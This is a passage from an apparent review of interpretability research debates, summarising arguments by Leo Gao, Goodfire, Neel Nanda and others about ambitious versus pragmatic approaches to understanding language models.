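Leo Gao defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He cites the work on sparse models to argue that circuits are becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful. He also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The list-closing circuit is a good example, since researchers could use it to predict which inputs would cause errors. One objection is that a capable model contains so much detail about the world that no person could hold a full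 explanation of the model in mind.

The two sides disagree more about what to attempt next than about current methods. Gao and colleagues say that their approach can't fully interpret the most capable models, and that such models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. They hope instead to build interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger ones. They also suggest training a sparse model to explain a dense one on a single important subject, such as deception. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is more confident that developers can make the most capable systems understandable, though the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

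*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that a full explanation could provide a guarantee that an AI system is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what pragmatic work could offer instead. This is a reason to continue only if such guarantees are achievable, which Nanda doubts. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether it improves a chosen measure. A method can raise a score without explaining why the model behaves as it does, and the score may miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

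*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. It agrees that research should be grounded in actual behaviour but argues that both sides miss something important. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include both approaches among six directions for the field. They say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.
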